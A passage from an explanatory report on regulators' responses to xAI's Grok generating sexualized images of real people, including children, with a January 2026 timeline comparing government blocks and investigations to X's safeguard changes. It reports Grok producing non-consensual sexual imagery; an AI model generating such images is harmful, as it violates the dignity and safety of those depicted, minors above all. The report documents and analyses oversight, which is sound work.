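In Brazil, where Julie Yukari had found Grok's pictures of her at the start of January, the data protection authority, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat sent X joint recommendations on January 20. The agencies told the company to stop Grok from generating sexualized images of children, or of adults without their consent. They also gave it 30 days to set up procedures for finding and removing such images already on X.

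X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. On February 11 the Brazilian agencies said X had not given enough evidence for these claims and that their own tests still found failures. They ordered the company to fix the problem and to show within five business days what it had done, or face possible fines.

Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked all of X for more than a month in 2024, so the country had good reason to expect the company to take an order seriously. This time, the agencies left X and Grok online and tested the company's claims. This was slower than a block, but it checked the safeguards better than Malaysia did by accepting X's confirmation.

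South Korea's media regulator formally asked X on January 14 for a plan to protect minors from sexual content made with Grok. Australia's eSafety regulator wrote to X in January to ask what safeguards it had against such misuse.

### Did the blocks make xAI change Grok?

The table sets the governments' actions beside the changes that the companies made.

| January 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
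|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | India and Malaysia send notices, and Ofcom demands an explanation | X warns users about illegal requests |
| 7–9 | Indonesia threatens a block, Malaysia sends a second notice and Japan asks for improvements | X limits images in @Grok replies to subscribers |
| 10–13 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Ofcom opens an investigation | X meets Indonesia's ministry |
| 14 | California opens an investigation | X announces limits on revealing edits of real people |
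| 15–16 | The Philippines announces and imposes its block | xAI offers the Philippines corrective measures |
| 20–23 | Brazil sends recommendations, and the Philippines and Malaysia restore access | X and xAI say the required safeguards are in place |

The restrictions of January 9 came before the blocks, so the blocks can't have caused them. Indonesia's threat on January 7 may have contributed, but by then X also faced demands from India, Malaysia and the UK. The Philippine block can't have caused the January 14 changes, because Aguda announced it hours after X had published them, according to SpaceDaily.

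Indonesia and Malaysia could have influenced the January 14 announcement. Both had blocked Grok by then, and X had met Indonesia's ministry on January 13. The geoblock in the announcement is also consistent with an attempt to satisfy governments with stricter laws. But Ofcom had opened an investigation on January 12, California opened one on January 14, and Apple was privately threatening during January to remove the Grok app from its store. The dates don't show which of these mattered most, and no public company document does either.

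The blocks got the companies to negotiate. X met with Indonesia within three days, while Japan was still waiting for a reply a week after its request. Malaysia and the Philippines could have used this leverage to insist on a published test before restoring access. Such a test could have been quick, since Reuters' second round of tests took two days.
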